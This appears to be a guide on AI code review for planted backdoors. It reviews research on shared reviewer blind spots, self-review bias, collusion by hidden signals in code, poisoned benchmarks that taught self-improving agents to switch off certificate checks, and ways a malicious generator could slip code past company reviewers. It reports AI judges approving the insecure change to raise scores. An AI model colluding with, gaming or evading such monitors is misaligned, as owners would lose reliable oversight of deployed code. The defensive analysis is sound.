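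*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) reports that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. The researchers had nine models judge other models' answers and found that, even after controlling for accuracy, the judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test. A reviewer model may likewise approve code too readily when it resembles the model that wrote it.

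Overlap varies a lot between tasks. On 568 forecasting questions, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If misses in code review were that closely correlated, two reviewers that each miss 20% would together miss about 16%. None of these studies used planted malicious code, so an owner can't take a value of *ρ* from them and has to measure it on test backdoors.

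Shared errors are especially damaging when models vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the 90.5% scored by the best single model.

If one reviewer reports a backdoor and supplies a witness, the code's owner can run the witness instead of relying on a vote, no matter how many other reviewers found nothing. This makes a lone correct reviewer much more useful than it would be in a legal quiz. Using more reviewers can also produce more false alarms, since two reviewers that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless pull requests can together flag up to 2%.

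A similar rule helped in *Viva La Vida* (2026), which used AI systems to search for mathematical proofs. In 3 of 12 cases, a Gemini model approved a claimed solution to an open problem and a GPT model rejected it. A system that relied on the Gemini model alone would have announced a solution in all three cases.

### Pairing models to review code

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviewers on 30 short works that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Ten were Python code, and the others were tutorials and presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors. One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. Claude and GPT-5.4 both missed the other 65 errors, compared with about 54 if their misses had been independent.

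The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was the stronger reviewer, not because it was a different model. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. On the code alone, Claude's new-session reviews had the best balance of precision and recall. The evidence is weak because a program matched the findings to the planted errors and nobody checked the matches by hand. The errors were also ordinary faults, not designed to evade a reviewer.

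Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found that a weaker reviewer can make good code worse. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems and review each other's solutions without running them. The reviewer could rewrite the program:

| Who wrote the code | Correct before review | After review by Claude | After review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
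| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's faulty programs and broke 13 that worked. A reviewer that only reports would have raised false alarms about those 13 programs and left them intact. Claude's code did better when Claude reviewed it, so a different model isn't always a better reviewer.

Different models can also fail together if they rely on the same misleading evidence. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) tested pairs of AI checks on unsafe proposals, which went through only if both checks approved them. When one model checked twice using the same data source, 74% of the proposals went through. Switching one check to another model family reduced this to 63%, giving one check an independent data source reduced it to 33%, and doing both reduced it to 23%.

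An owner who can pay for two reviews should probably use capable models from different developers and give them different evidence. For example, one reviewer could read the generator's explanation of a change while the other sees only the code and the owner's original request, so a misleading explanation could deceive only the first. Adding a weaker trusted model is also sensible, because it may report an obvious backdoor that a capable model deliberately hides.

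### When a model reviews its own code

If the model that wrote the code also reviews it, the review should take place in a new conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate code changes and other actions, either in the conversation where the model had produced them or in a new one. Models were more lenient in the original conversation, particularly towards faulty code.

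One measure of this is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen working change above a randomly chosen faulty one. It was 0.99 when the model saw its own code in a new conversation, but 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same response. In another test, where hidden instructions had led the model to write insecure code, the bias made it five times more likely to approve that code.

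The bias came from presenting the code as the model's own earlier output in the conversation. Merely telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. The bias was also much weaker when the code presented this way came from another model, so a developer who tests a self-reviewing system on a fixed collection of other models' code could miss the problem.

A model can recognise its own style even in a new conversation. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models graded their own work too generously, and that on programming tasks this bias was stronger when they recognised the work as theirs. *Style, Not Self* (2026) suggests a less worrying explanation for part of the bias, which is that a model may favour a style its own code happens to share. Claude Haiku preferred its own programs to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, while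 other judges preferred Haiku's 63% to 64% of the time. But Haiku also tended to choose well-documented code when neither program was its own. After the researchers made the programs' style more uniform, they found no significant self-preference.

These biases are easier to correct than a harmful aim. If training gave the generator an aim that leads it to plant backdoors, a copy of the same model has that aim too, however the conversation is structured, and could recognise a backdoor without reporting it.

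### Drexler's case for many different checkers

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and a 2022 post, *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, that people can have very capable AI systems check one another without fully trusting any of them. He said that collusion to deceive users, which many people had assumed would happen, is fragile because every system involved has to keep the secret, and that the people who set the systems up can make it more fragile.

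People who use AI to check code can choose systems that differ in their training, knowledge and goals. They can give each one a narrow task, without memory of earlier tasks, and block private communication between them. One system might search for hidden triggers, another might compare the code with the owner's request, and a third might write tests. If none of them knows who wrote the code or will remember the review, they have no way to trade favours. An accurate report from any one of them is enough to expose a backdoor.

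Suppose five reviewers all detect a backdoor and each has a 50% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is about 3%. If they are copies of one model and always make the same choice, that chance rises to 50%. The strength of Drexler's argument therefore depends on how different the systems are.

In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected schemes that rely on AI systems to check one another. He argued that sufficiently capable systems could coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, and might then act as a single agent. This would be easiest for copies of one model, because each can predict the others by considering what it would do itself. Withholding information about the other systems makes coordination harder, but the model that wrote the code can still hide a message in it. A similar model could recognize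 an odd variable name or an unusual arrangement of functions as a signal not to report the malicious code.

No current evidence settles whether future systems could coordinate in this way. The measurements of shared errors raise a more immediate problem, because reviewers can fail together without colluding. Five honest reviewers with the same blind spot will all approve the same backdoor. Drexler's proposal addresses reviewers that deliberately stay silent, but an owner still has to test whether the reviewers share blind spots.

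### Tools and agents

Drexler's narrow checkers resemble an older proposal to build AI as a tool. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described it in 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. His example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. He suggested that a much more capable AI system could likewise calculate which action best serves a goal and explain the result, whereas an agent would also carry out the action.

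Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that developers would be under pressure to turn tools into agents. One reason is speed, since a system that waits for a person to approve each step will lose to one that doesn't. The other is intelligence, because a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use its computing time will learn more and solve harder problems than one that only processes what people give it.

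Both arguments apply to code review. A reviewer that receives a file and returns comments is close to Karnofsky's tool. It becomes more useful if it can search the codebase, run the program and design tests for its suspicions, but it then chooses its own actions. It also needs access to more of the owner's systems and comes into closer contact with the code under review. The malicious package that ran inside a security company's scanner shows the danger.

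Karnofsky's distinction can still guide the design, because a reviewer can investigate a program without having the power to change it. The reviewer can investigate freely inside a sealed-off copy of the system and affect the real one only through its report.

Branwen's point about speed suggests that this arrangement will be hard to maintain. Once a reviewer has been right many times, waiting for a person to read its reports will look wasteful, and the owner will be tempted to let the reviewer fix or merge the code. The need to investigate also affects the choice of model, because the models best at long, self-directed investigations tend to be the newest and most capable, which people have the least reason to trust.

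### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that no reader of source code could detect. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people write and read, into the machine code that a computer runs. Compilers are themselves programs, and an existing compiler usually translates the source of the next version. Thompson's attack uses this in three steps:

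1. The attacker changes the compiler so that whenever it translates the login program, it adds a backdoor.
2. The attacker makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler translates its own source code, it adds both changes to the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this version, then restores the original, clean source code.

From then on, the source code for the login program and the compiler is clean, but anyone who compiles them with the altered compiler still gets a login program with a backdoor and another altered compiler. Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

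David A. Wheeler, a software security researcher, later developed a test for such attacks called *diverse double-compiling*. An engineer compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is an accurate translation of its source, the final file should be identical to the suspect compiler. The test requires that each compiler always produce the same output from the same source, and that the unrelated compiler not have the same backdoor.

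Language models have no practical equivalent. Two developers who trained on the same data would still get different models, so a mismatch would prove nothing. Nobody can read a trained model like source code, so an owner can judge whether a reviewer is sound only by testing it and knowing where it came from, including which AI systems helped build it.

### Contaminated coding agents

Some experimental coding agents now rewrite parts of themselves. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) tested whether an attacker could corrupt such an agent by supplying only a benchmark, the set of tasks the agent uses to measure its performance. In the three systems they studied, the underlying language model stayed fixed, but the agent could change its own instructions or tools after seeing its scores.

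The main attack involved the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A program that doesn't check them may send private data to an impostor. In the poisoned benchmark, the test servers had certificates that no recognised authority had issued, so the agent could pass only by switching the check off. A clean version had the same tasks but valid certificates. Roesner and Kohno then gave each evolved agent ten new tasks, three times each, in which nothing called for switching off the check. The number of insecure solutions in each run was:

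| System | Language model | After the clean benchmark | After the poisoned benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 of 30 | 0 and 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | Qwen3.5-397B | 0 and 0 of 30 | 30 and 30 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (modified) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not run | 0 and 0 of 30 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B | 0 and 0 of 30 | 30 and 30 of 30 |
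| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not run | 30 of 30 (one run) |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 of 30 | 30 and 30 of 30 |

Agents developed the insecure habit only when the benchmark required it, but then carried it over to tasks that didn't. Some of the new instructions were to switch off the check "when needed", but the agent switched it off every time. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the insecure setting an option the user had to select, and gpt-oss-120b never used the insecure tool it had built.

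The attack has clear limits. Roesner and Kohno had to change the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions, which originally discouraged improvements aimed at particular tasks. They had much less success teaching the agents to insert a backdoor that released sensitive data in response to a keyword, because the models generally treated it as a peculiarity of the test material. The habit that did spread was a common, conspicuous bad practice that ordinary security software could find.

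The Self-Improving Coding Agent had a review committee of three AI judges, each with different instructions, but the committee let the change through. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three judges endorsed it as a way to raise the score. Roesner and Kohno also tried adding a security reviewer with instructions to veto unsafe changes. It approved the first one, saying the setting applied only to tests, and half of the solutions to the new tasks were then insecure. In the next round the reviewer objected, and all the solutions were safe. Each of these reviewers worked inside the process it was meant to check, where a higher score counted as success.

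The contamination was also hard to remove. After further rounds on the clean benchmark, at least 28 of 30 solutions were still insecure in every system, and after rounds on a general security benchmark, at least 27 were. A benchmark designed with knowledge of the original attack reduced the number of insecure solutions to 8 in the Darwin Gödel Machine and to zero in the other two systems, but only Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction completely.

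### What to ask about a reviewer's origin

An owner can't repeat a reviewer's training, but can ask its supplier:

- **Which language model does the reviewer use, and how is it related to the generator's?** Two products with different names may run on the same model, or one model may have learned from the other's output.
- **Who wrote its instructions and tools, and did an AI system change them?** If the generator helped to build the reviewer, someone outside that process should inspect the changes.
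- **Which benchmarks and feedback shaped it, and who controlled them?** Training that rewards a reviewer for approving code that passes tests could teach it to excuse insecure code that passes.
- **Which exact version is running?** Song recorded the models requested for the experiment but couldn't confirm which versions the providers had actually supplied. A reviewer that changes without notice can make earlier test results worthless.
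- **Which planted backdoors did both the reviewer and the generator's own model miss?** Separate scores can't reveal this overlap, so the supplier needs to provide results for each test case.

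## What the reviewer reads, runs and reports

An AI code review usually has six steps. The reviewer collects the change, gathers context, forms a suspicion, tests the suspicion by running code in isolation, writes a report and passes it to a person. Each step has a version cheap enough to use on every pull request and a more thorough version that costs more or takes longer.

| Step | Cheap option | Thorough option | What the cheap option misses |
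|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the change | The final diff, without generated files | Every commit, file and new outside package | Code in the skipped files and packages |
| Gather context | A few lines around the change | The whole codebase and the owner's request | Effects that depend on code elsewhere |
| Form a suspicion | One general request to find problems | Many narrow searches | Problems in places the model never looks at closely |
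| Test the suspicion | Ask a model to think again | Run the code in a sealed-off copy | Behaviour that is hard to predict from reading |
| Report | A verdict and a reason | Location, trigger, effect and witness | Details that let a person check the verdict quickly |
| Pass it to a person | People look only at alarms | People also read a sample of clean changes | Whatever the reviewer overlooked |

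Most of the evidence on these options comes from companies describing their own reviewers. Most of the companies built these reviewers to find mistakes and vulnerabilities, and they publish little about what the reviewers miss.

### Collecting the change

Companies often trim the diff before a model reads it. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the reviewer that the internet infrastructure company runs on its own engineers' code. The system first removes lock files (which record the exact version of each outside package that a program uses), copies of other projects' code, compressed JavaScript, and files that have a marker such as `@generated` in their first few lines. It keeps database migrations, which change how a database stores its data, because they need review even when a tool has marked them as generated.

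This saves money on harmless code, but a malicious generator with access to the rules could use them to choose where to hide harmful code. It could put the code in a compressed file, put it in an ordinary file and add the marker, or edit a lock file so that the program installs a malicious package. To catch planted code, an owner can rebuild generated files from their sources and compare the results, and can scan outside packages separately.

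### Giving the reviewer the whole codebase

The clearest comparison of reviewing a diff with reviewing a whole codebase comes from Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI, who had people judge AI review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 was given only the diff, it reviewed quickly and found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

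The researchers added codebase access and code execution together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The judgements were also uncertain. In a talk about the work, Trębacz said even very experienced engineers find it hard to tell whether a comment is correct when they don't maintain the system.

Access to the whole codebase helps a reviewer interpret the library's exemption for card 40417. The reviewer can search for the number, and if it also appears in the settings for the library's test machines, the exemption is probably for a staff test card. If it appears nowhere else, the exemption is harder to explain.

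Some of the information a reviewer needs isn't in the codebase. Cloudflare's reviewers often don't know why a system is designed the way it is, and can't confirm that every other program has been updated to work with a changed interface. Trębacz added that a reviewer often lacks the developer's intentions and the full environment in which the code will run. Those intentions matter most when the reviewer is looking for planted code, so the owner should give the reviewer the original request.

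Codex Security, a reviewer that OpenAI released in 2026 to search for vulnerabilities, also writes a *threat model* for each codebase. According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, this describes where outsiders can enter the system, which parts trust each other, and which parts are risky. The owner can edit it. The library's threat model might include the rule that only staff can waive fines, and only through the lending database. An exemption written into the code would then stand out. But if the generator wrote the whole codebase, a threat model based on that codebase may describe a backdoor as intended behaviour, so someone has to compare the threat model with what the library ordered.

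Text in the codebase and the pull request can also mislead the reviewer. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) reports that the company's model does not necessarily believe a comment claiming that the code below it has no bug. Cloudflare removes certain tags from pull request descriptions because a submitter could use them to insert new instructions into the reviewer's prompt. This stops a submitter from faking the prompt's structure, but a false explanation in ordinary English still reaches the reviewer.

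### How much effort the reviewer spends

OpenAI runs its reviewer on every internal pull request as well as on outside ones. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex, OpenAI's coding system, wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led to a change in the code, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests.

These percentages don't measure accuracy directly. An engineer may ignore a correct comment to save time, or accept a wrong one because the change is harmless. The lower figure for Codex's code could mean that the reviewer raised more false alarms there, or that people took less care over code they hadn't written. More than 80% of reactions to the reviewer's comments were positive, but those reactions don't cover the problems it missed, and OpenAI had accepted lower recall to keep false alarms down.

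Trębacz and colleagues also tested how well a reviewer works with less computation. They collected faults in OpenAI's code that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. They then counted how many of these faults GPT-5.1-Codex found with different budgets of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. It still found a large share of the serious faults with a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used to write the code. Larger budgets mostly reduced false alarms.

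The reviewer found a smaller share of the faults in Codex's code than in human-written code, and that share fell faster as the budget shrank. Shortening reviews to save money may therefore reduce detection most in the code that a company's engineers are least likely to have read.

The test covers only faults that one AI reviewer had already found and a person had confirmed, so it can't measure how many faults both reviewers miss. Most of these faults were mistakes rather than code designed to escape review. Trębacz and colleagues concluded that the reviewer remained about as effective on Codex's work as on people's. This is reasonable evidence that the reviewer helps with ordinary bugs. It is much weaker evidence that the reviewer catches backdoors, especially because the same model writes and reviews the code. A fault that the model overlooks in both roles is unlikely to appear in these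 figures.

### Dividing the search among specialists

Cloudflare began by sending a diff to a model with a general request to find bugs. The model returned vague suggestions, reported syntax errors that didn't exist, and recommended adding error handling to functions that already had it. Cloudflare now uses up to seven specialist reviewers, which cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, software releases, company engineering rules, and whether the project's instructions for AI systems are up to date. A more capable model coordinates them. It removes duplicates, rereads the code when a finding is uncertain, drops doubtful findings, and posts a single comment.

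The size of a change largely determines how many specialists read it. A change of ten lines or fewer normally gets the coordinator and one general reviewer, at an average cost of $0.20. A change of more than 100 lines gets all the specialists, at an average cost of $1.68. A change of any size also gets all the specialists if a file's path suggests that it relates to security. In its first 30 days the system reviewed about 48,000 pull requests, and half of all reviews finished in under four minutes.

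These rules treat small changes as low risk, but a malicious author can make a change small on purpose. The two-line exemption for card 40417 would get the lightest review unless the file's path looked security-related. Even the security specialist might let it pass, because it is told to ignore "theoretical risks that require unlikely preconditions", and a backdoor's trigger is an unlikely precondition.

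Cloudflare wrote that instruction so that engineers wouldn't learn to ignore speculative warnings, and the system averages only 1.2 findings per review. An owner worried about planted code should instead treat an unexplained, unlikely condition as suspicious. The owner could also set the level of review by what the changed code can affect, such as money, passwords or personal data, instead of by its length.

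Cloudflare's system can approve or block a pull request as well as report on it. It is deliberately biased towards approval, so a single warning in an otherwise clean change doesn't block it. An engineer can force an approval by typing "break glass", which happened on 0.6% of pull requests. That low figure, which Cloudflare is proud of, doesn't measure how often the reviewer approved something it should have blocked.

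Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to search more than fifty of the company's codebases for vulnerabilities. Cloudflare estimated that a single session on a codebase of 100,000 lines could usefully cover perhaps 0.1% of the places an attacker might exploit before the model ran out of room for more text. It therefore had a model map each codebase first, then ran about fifty searches at a time, each for one type of attack in one area. The searching models also listed places they had not covered thoroughly, and the system queued those places to be searched again.

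### From one verdict to an investigation

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, built a reviewer called BewAIre specifically to find malicious code. *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* (Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues) describes its first version. A model read the diff and some information about the author and the codebase, classified the change as malicious or benign, and gave its reasons. Security engineers received the verdicts and investigated the changes flagged as malicious.

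The model's judgement got worse as diffs got larger, and attackers often hide code in very large changes. BewAIre therefore split large diffs into pieces, between files where possible, and flagged the whole change as malicious if it judged any piece malicious. This works well when the harmful code sits in one piece, but an attacker could evade it by spreading the code across several. For example, one piece might write passwords to a log, and another might send the log to an outside address, as many legitimate programs do.

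The first version had reached its limits after a few months of tuning. More capable models gave better answers but cost more, large changes didn't fit into a single request, and the model had to judge each change without looking anything up. Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues, in *From single pull requests to full software packages*, describe the two-stage system that Datadog built in response:

1. A cheap model reads every change and decides whether anything looks suspicious. If nothing does, the review ends.
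2. If something does, a more capable model investigates. It can open files, compare commits, look up the author's history and check the outside packages that the change uses.

The second model can also find a harmful commit that a later commit reversed. The final diff wouldn't show the harmful code, but an automated build might already have run it.

In one real attack, a pull request added a file whose name contained a disguised command to download and run a program. The first model decoded the name and flagged the pull request. The second flagged the author's account, which was seven days old and had no followers. Account details help against outside attackers, but they are little use when the code comes from the owner's generator, which submits harmless and malicious changes from the same legitimate account.

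The second stage improved BewAIre's accuracy mainly by clearing harmless changes that the first had flagged. It can't catch attacks that the first stage misses, because it reviews only flagged changes. Datadog therefore made the first stage flag changes more readily. Datadog also found that the cheap model accepted web addresses that imitated the company's own, since it had no way to look them up. To fix this, Datadog added an ordinary program that compares every address in a change with a list of likely imitations.

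Outside packages are often too large for the second model to read whole. Datadog tried splitting them into pieces, but got better results by giving the model a map of the package's files and letting it choose which to open. This used fewer tokens and avoided the errors that large packages had caused. Datadog estimated that scanning a typical package costs about 2.5 cents, assuming that 95% of packages never reach the second stage. The token savings come partly from files the model never opens, so a backdoor in a file with an uninteresting name is more likely to be missed.

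### Testing a suspicion

Several of the security reviewers that companies introduced in 2026 try to confirm a suspected problem before a person sees it. The method that takes fewer resources is to have a model reconsider the code. Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) describes Claude Code Security, in which Claude rechecks each of its findings and tries to prove or disprove it. People then see the findings that pass this check, with severity and confidence ratings.

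Cloudflare has a separate model, with different instructions, try to refute the first model's findings, and it isn't allowed to add its own. The company found this much more effective than telling one model to be careful. However, a second reviewer can misunderstand what the program does in the same way as the first.

Running the code is more thorough. In Cloudflare's searches, Mythos Preview wrote a small program to trigger the suspected bug, ran it, and revised its theory if nothing happened. According to *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026), Google's CodeMender similarly builds an attack on the suspected flaw and runs it in a customer-managed sandbox (a sealed-off environment).

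OpenAI's Codex Security can cut out a small piece of a program and run it on many different inputs. It can also use a *constraint solver*, which looks for values that satisfy a set of conditions. In the library's fine function, trying random card numbers would probably miss 40417, but a constraint solver could start from the conditions "the book is 30 days late" and "the fine is zero" and work back to the number. If the function stored only a hash of the card number, the solver would fail as well.

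When Codex Security can't reproduce a problem, it marks the finding as unvalidated and records what it tried. This is important for backdoors, because a reviewer may see a suspicious branch in the code without being able to trigger it. A system that discarded every finding it couldn't reproduce would discard the best-hidden backdoors.

A test run that shows nothing suspicious is weak evidence that code is safe. A malicious program may wait for a particular date, or do nothing without internet access, which most sandboxes block. The easiest way to run the code is with the project's existing tests, but these provide even weaker evidence if the generator wrote them too.

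These reviewers also look mainly for vulnerabilities, such as ways for an outsider to take control of a program. The exemption for card 40417 doesn't let anyone break in, so a reviewer with a fixed list of vulnerability types could run every test correctly and never report it. Anyone using these products to find planted code should add a separate search for behaviour the owner didn't ask for.

OpenAI reported that Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million commits in 30 days and found 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity problems. It also reported that false positives had fallen by more than half during earlier testing. Neither result measures how many problems the tool missed.

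The products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also propose fixes, which people have to approve. A proposed fix is new code from an AI system, so it needs its own review. When Cloudflare let a model write patches, a few fixed the original bug but broke something else.

### What a usable report contains

A usable report lets someone check the claim without repeating the investigation. For the library's exemption, it could be as short as this:

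- Location: the second and third lines of `late_fee`, which this pull request adds.
- Trigger: card number 40417.
- Effect: the fine is zero, however late the book is.
- Witness: for a book 30 days late, the function returns 0 for card 40417 and 300 for card 40418.
- Unexplained: the number appears nowhere else in the codebase, and the library's request doesn't mention an exemption.

A report with only a verdict leaves most of this work to the reader. Trębacz said that more than once she thought a comment on her own code was wrong, and found out only after an hour of close study that the reviewer was right. Someone with less time or less knowledge of the code might have dismissed the comment.

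Vague wording causes similar trouble. Cloudflare found that models tend to report problems whether or not the code has any, and findings hedged with words such as "possibly" far outnumbered the solid ones. Its search system now requires reports in a fixed format. If the format has a field for the trigger, the reviewer has to name one or visibly leave it blank.

Codex Security reports the commands it ran, their output and whether they succeeded. A person should still rerun the test in an isolated environment, because the AI reviewer can make mistakes in writing it.

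Even when the reviewer finds no problems, its report should list the files it read, the files it skipped, the suspicions it tested and the tests it couldn't run. "No problems found" means little if the reviewer opened only 3 of the 40 files in a change.

### Treating a clean review as a guarantee

Trębacz said in her talk that people were already starting to rely on the reviewer as proof that code was safe to deploy. This looks sensible in everyday work because malicious code is rare, so a clean review is almost always right.

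The company in the earlier example receives 10,000 pull requests a year, 10 of them malicious. If its reviewer catches 80% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags about 1% of the rest, the reviewer passes 9,892 pull requests, 2 of them malicious. A clean review therefore lowers the chance that a pull request is malicious from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5,000.

If the reviewer caught only 20% of the malicious pull requests, it would pass 8 of them. A pull request with a clean review would still have about a 1 in 1,200 chance of being malicious, so the review would have achieved very little. But clean reviews would be right 99.92% of the time, compared with 99.98% for the better reviewer. Engineers couldn't notice that difference from experience, particularly if nobody discovered the backdoors that got through.

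Companies' published results can add to this confidence. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its AI reviewer. Humans still decide whether to approve changes. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect, but that figure doesn't account for problems the reviewer missed. The reviewer found nothing in 69% of pull requests under 50 lines, and a change that small can easily contain a backdoor.

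AI review also changes what people look for. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who answered a question about how their reviewing had changed, 71% said it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Interviewees who could trust AI review to deal with many of the defects felt less concerned about looking for defects themselves.

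Leaving the details to an AI reviewer may be a good use of people's time when the danger is a badly designed program. But planted code can be a small detail in a well-designed one, and if people stop reading details, only the AI reviewer can catch it before it reaches the finished software. The developers in the study worried about relying too much on AI, and those who used it for review reported no less difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests. The study relies on what developers said about their work, so it doesn't show how many faults they missed.

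*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews influenced where the developers looked, and the developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones. They saved no time and felt no more confident.

Reliance on AI review could also make people worse at reviewing. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) theorizes, from what software practitioners have written, that people learn to review through practice, and that shallow reviews leave them understanding the code less well, which makes their later reviews weaker. The practitioners disagreed about whether fully automated review makes code more secure. The theory is plausible but still needs testing against measurements of what reviewers catch.

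Organisations have adopted opposite rules on human review. Newman and colleagues note that StrongDM, a company that has AI agents develop software, tells those agents that people must not review the code. The open-source project Debian and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every pull request. Even when a rule requires human review, the person may only glance at the AI reviewer's verdict.

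Engineers can keep human review independent by reading a random sample of pull requests before they see the AI reviewer's report. Their findings would show some of what the AI misses, and the reading would keep them in practice. They need time set aside for it. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated organisational support for reviewing among the most helpful measures, along with having authors and tools do more of the checking before a pull request reaches a human reviewer.

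## Testing a reviewer and setting its alarm level

Everyday use doesn't reveal which backdoors a reviewer misses, so the owner of a codebase has to plant some. A tester collects harmless changes, adds malicious code to copies of some of them, and counts how many of each kind the reviewer flags. Recall is the share of malicious changes flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless changes flagged. Both numbers depend on correct labels, and it is hard to be sure that code is harmless.

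### Deciding what counts as a backdoor

*Improved Monitoring of Backdoor Insertion During Code Refactoring* (Lohrbeer, 2025) describes a test on refactoring, which means rewriting code more cleanly without changing what it does. In one set of runs, a model refactored programs honestly. In another, it also had to insert a backdoor and write a secret test to prove the backdoor was there. In both sets, the new code had to pass the program's original tests. A rewrite counted as backdoored if the secret test gave different results on the old and new versions.

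A monitoring model then rated how suspicious each rewrite looked. One honest rewrite got a high rating, and when Lohrbeer read the code, he found it suspicious too. He then had a model search for secret tests that would expose the honest rewrites. It succeeded for 41% of them, which means they contained backdoors by the experiment's definition. Lohrbeer had only 60 samples, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 30% to 54%, but even 30% would spoil the test.

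For example, a model might repair the library's fine function so that a negative number of days produces a fine of zero instead of a credit. The repair would still count as a backdoor, because a secret test with minus 30 days would give different results on the two versions.

Labels like these distort the scores in both directions. Suppose a test has 100 planted backdoors and 100 honest rewrites, and 41 of the honest rewrites are mislabelled as backdoored because they change the code's behaviour. A reviewer that flags only the 100 planted backdoors is correct every time, but scores a recall of 71% (100 of 141). A reviewer that flags every change in behaviour gets a perfect score, although it has wrongly flagged 41 honest rewrites.

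Lohrbeer concluded that a difference in behaviour should count as a backdoor only if it is a vulnerability. Under that definition, the repaired fine function would not be a backdoor, but neither would the exemption for card 40417, which doesn't let anyone break in. A safer way to test a reviewer is to write down what the owner asked for, plant code that plainly violates it, and have a person look at every change in behaviour that turns up in the honest code.

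Mistaken labels also limit how small an error rate a test can measure. If 1% of the supposedly harmless changes contain a real flaw, a perfect reviewer will appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, addressed this problem in a test set for vulnerability detection. When reviewers disagreed about a sample, AWS moved it to an unscored pool instead of relabelling it, so a mistaken challenge could remove a sample but not add a wrong label. AWS repeated the process until independent reviewers disputed fewer than 3% of the scored samples. A person then checked 100 of these at random and found no errors, though the error rate could still be as high as about 3%. The disputed samples are probably the hardest ones, so a test without them will make every reviewer look better.

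### A near-perfect score on ten malicious packages

Many studies combine precision and recall into one number, called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. The software company's reviewer in the earlier example had 80% recall and 7% precision, which gives an F1 of 0.14. Suppose someone tests the same reviewer on 10 malicious changes and 100 harmless ones. It catches 8 and, at a false-positive rate of 1%, raises one false alarm, so its F1 is 0.84. The score is higher because the test contains far fewer harmless changes, not because the reviewer improved. An F1 score therefore applies only to the mix of malicious and harmless code in the test.

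*Mind the Gap* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on 3,700 harmless and 370 malicious Python packages from PyPI. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, had an average F1 of 0.99 at telling them apart. The average for all 13 models was 0.57, and the lowest was 0.31.

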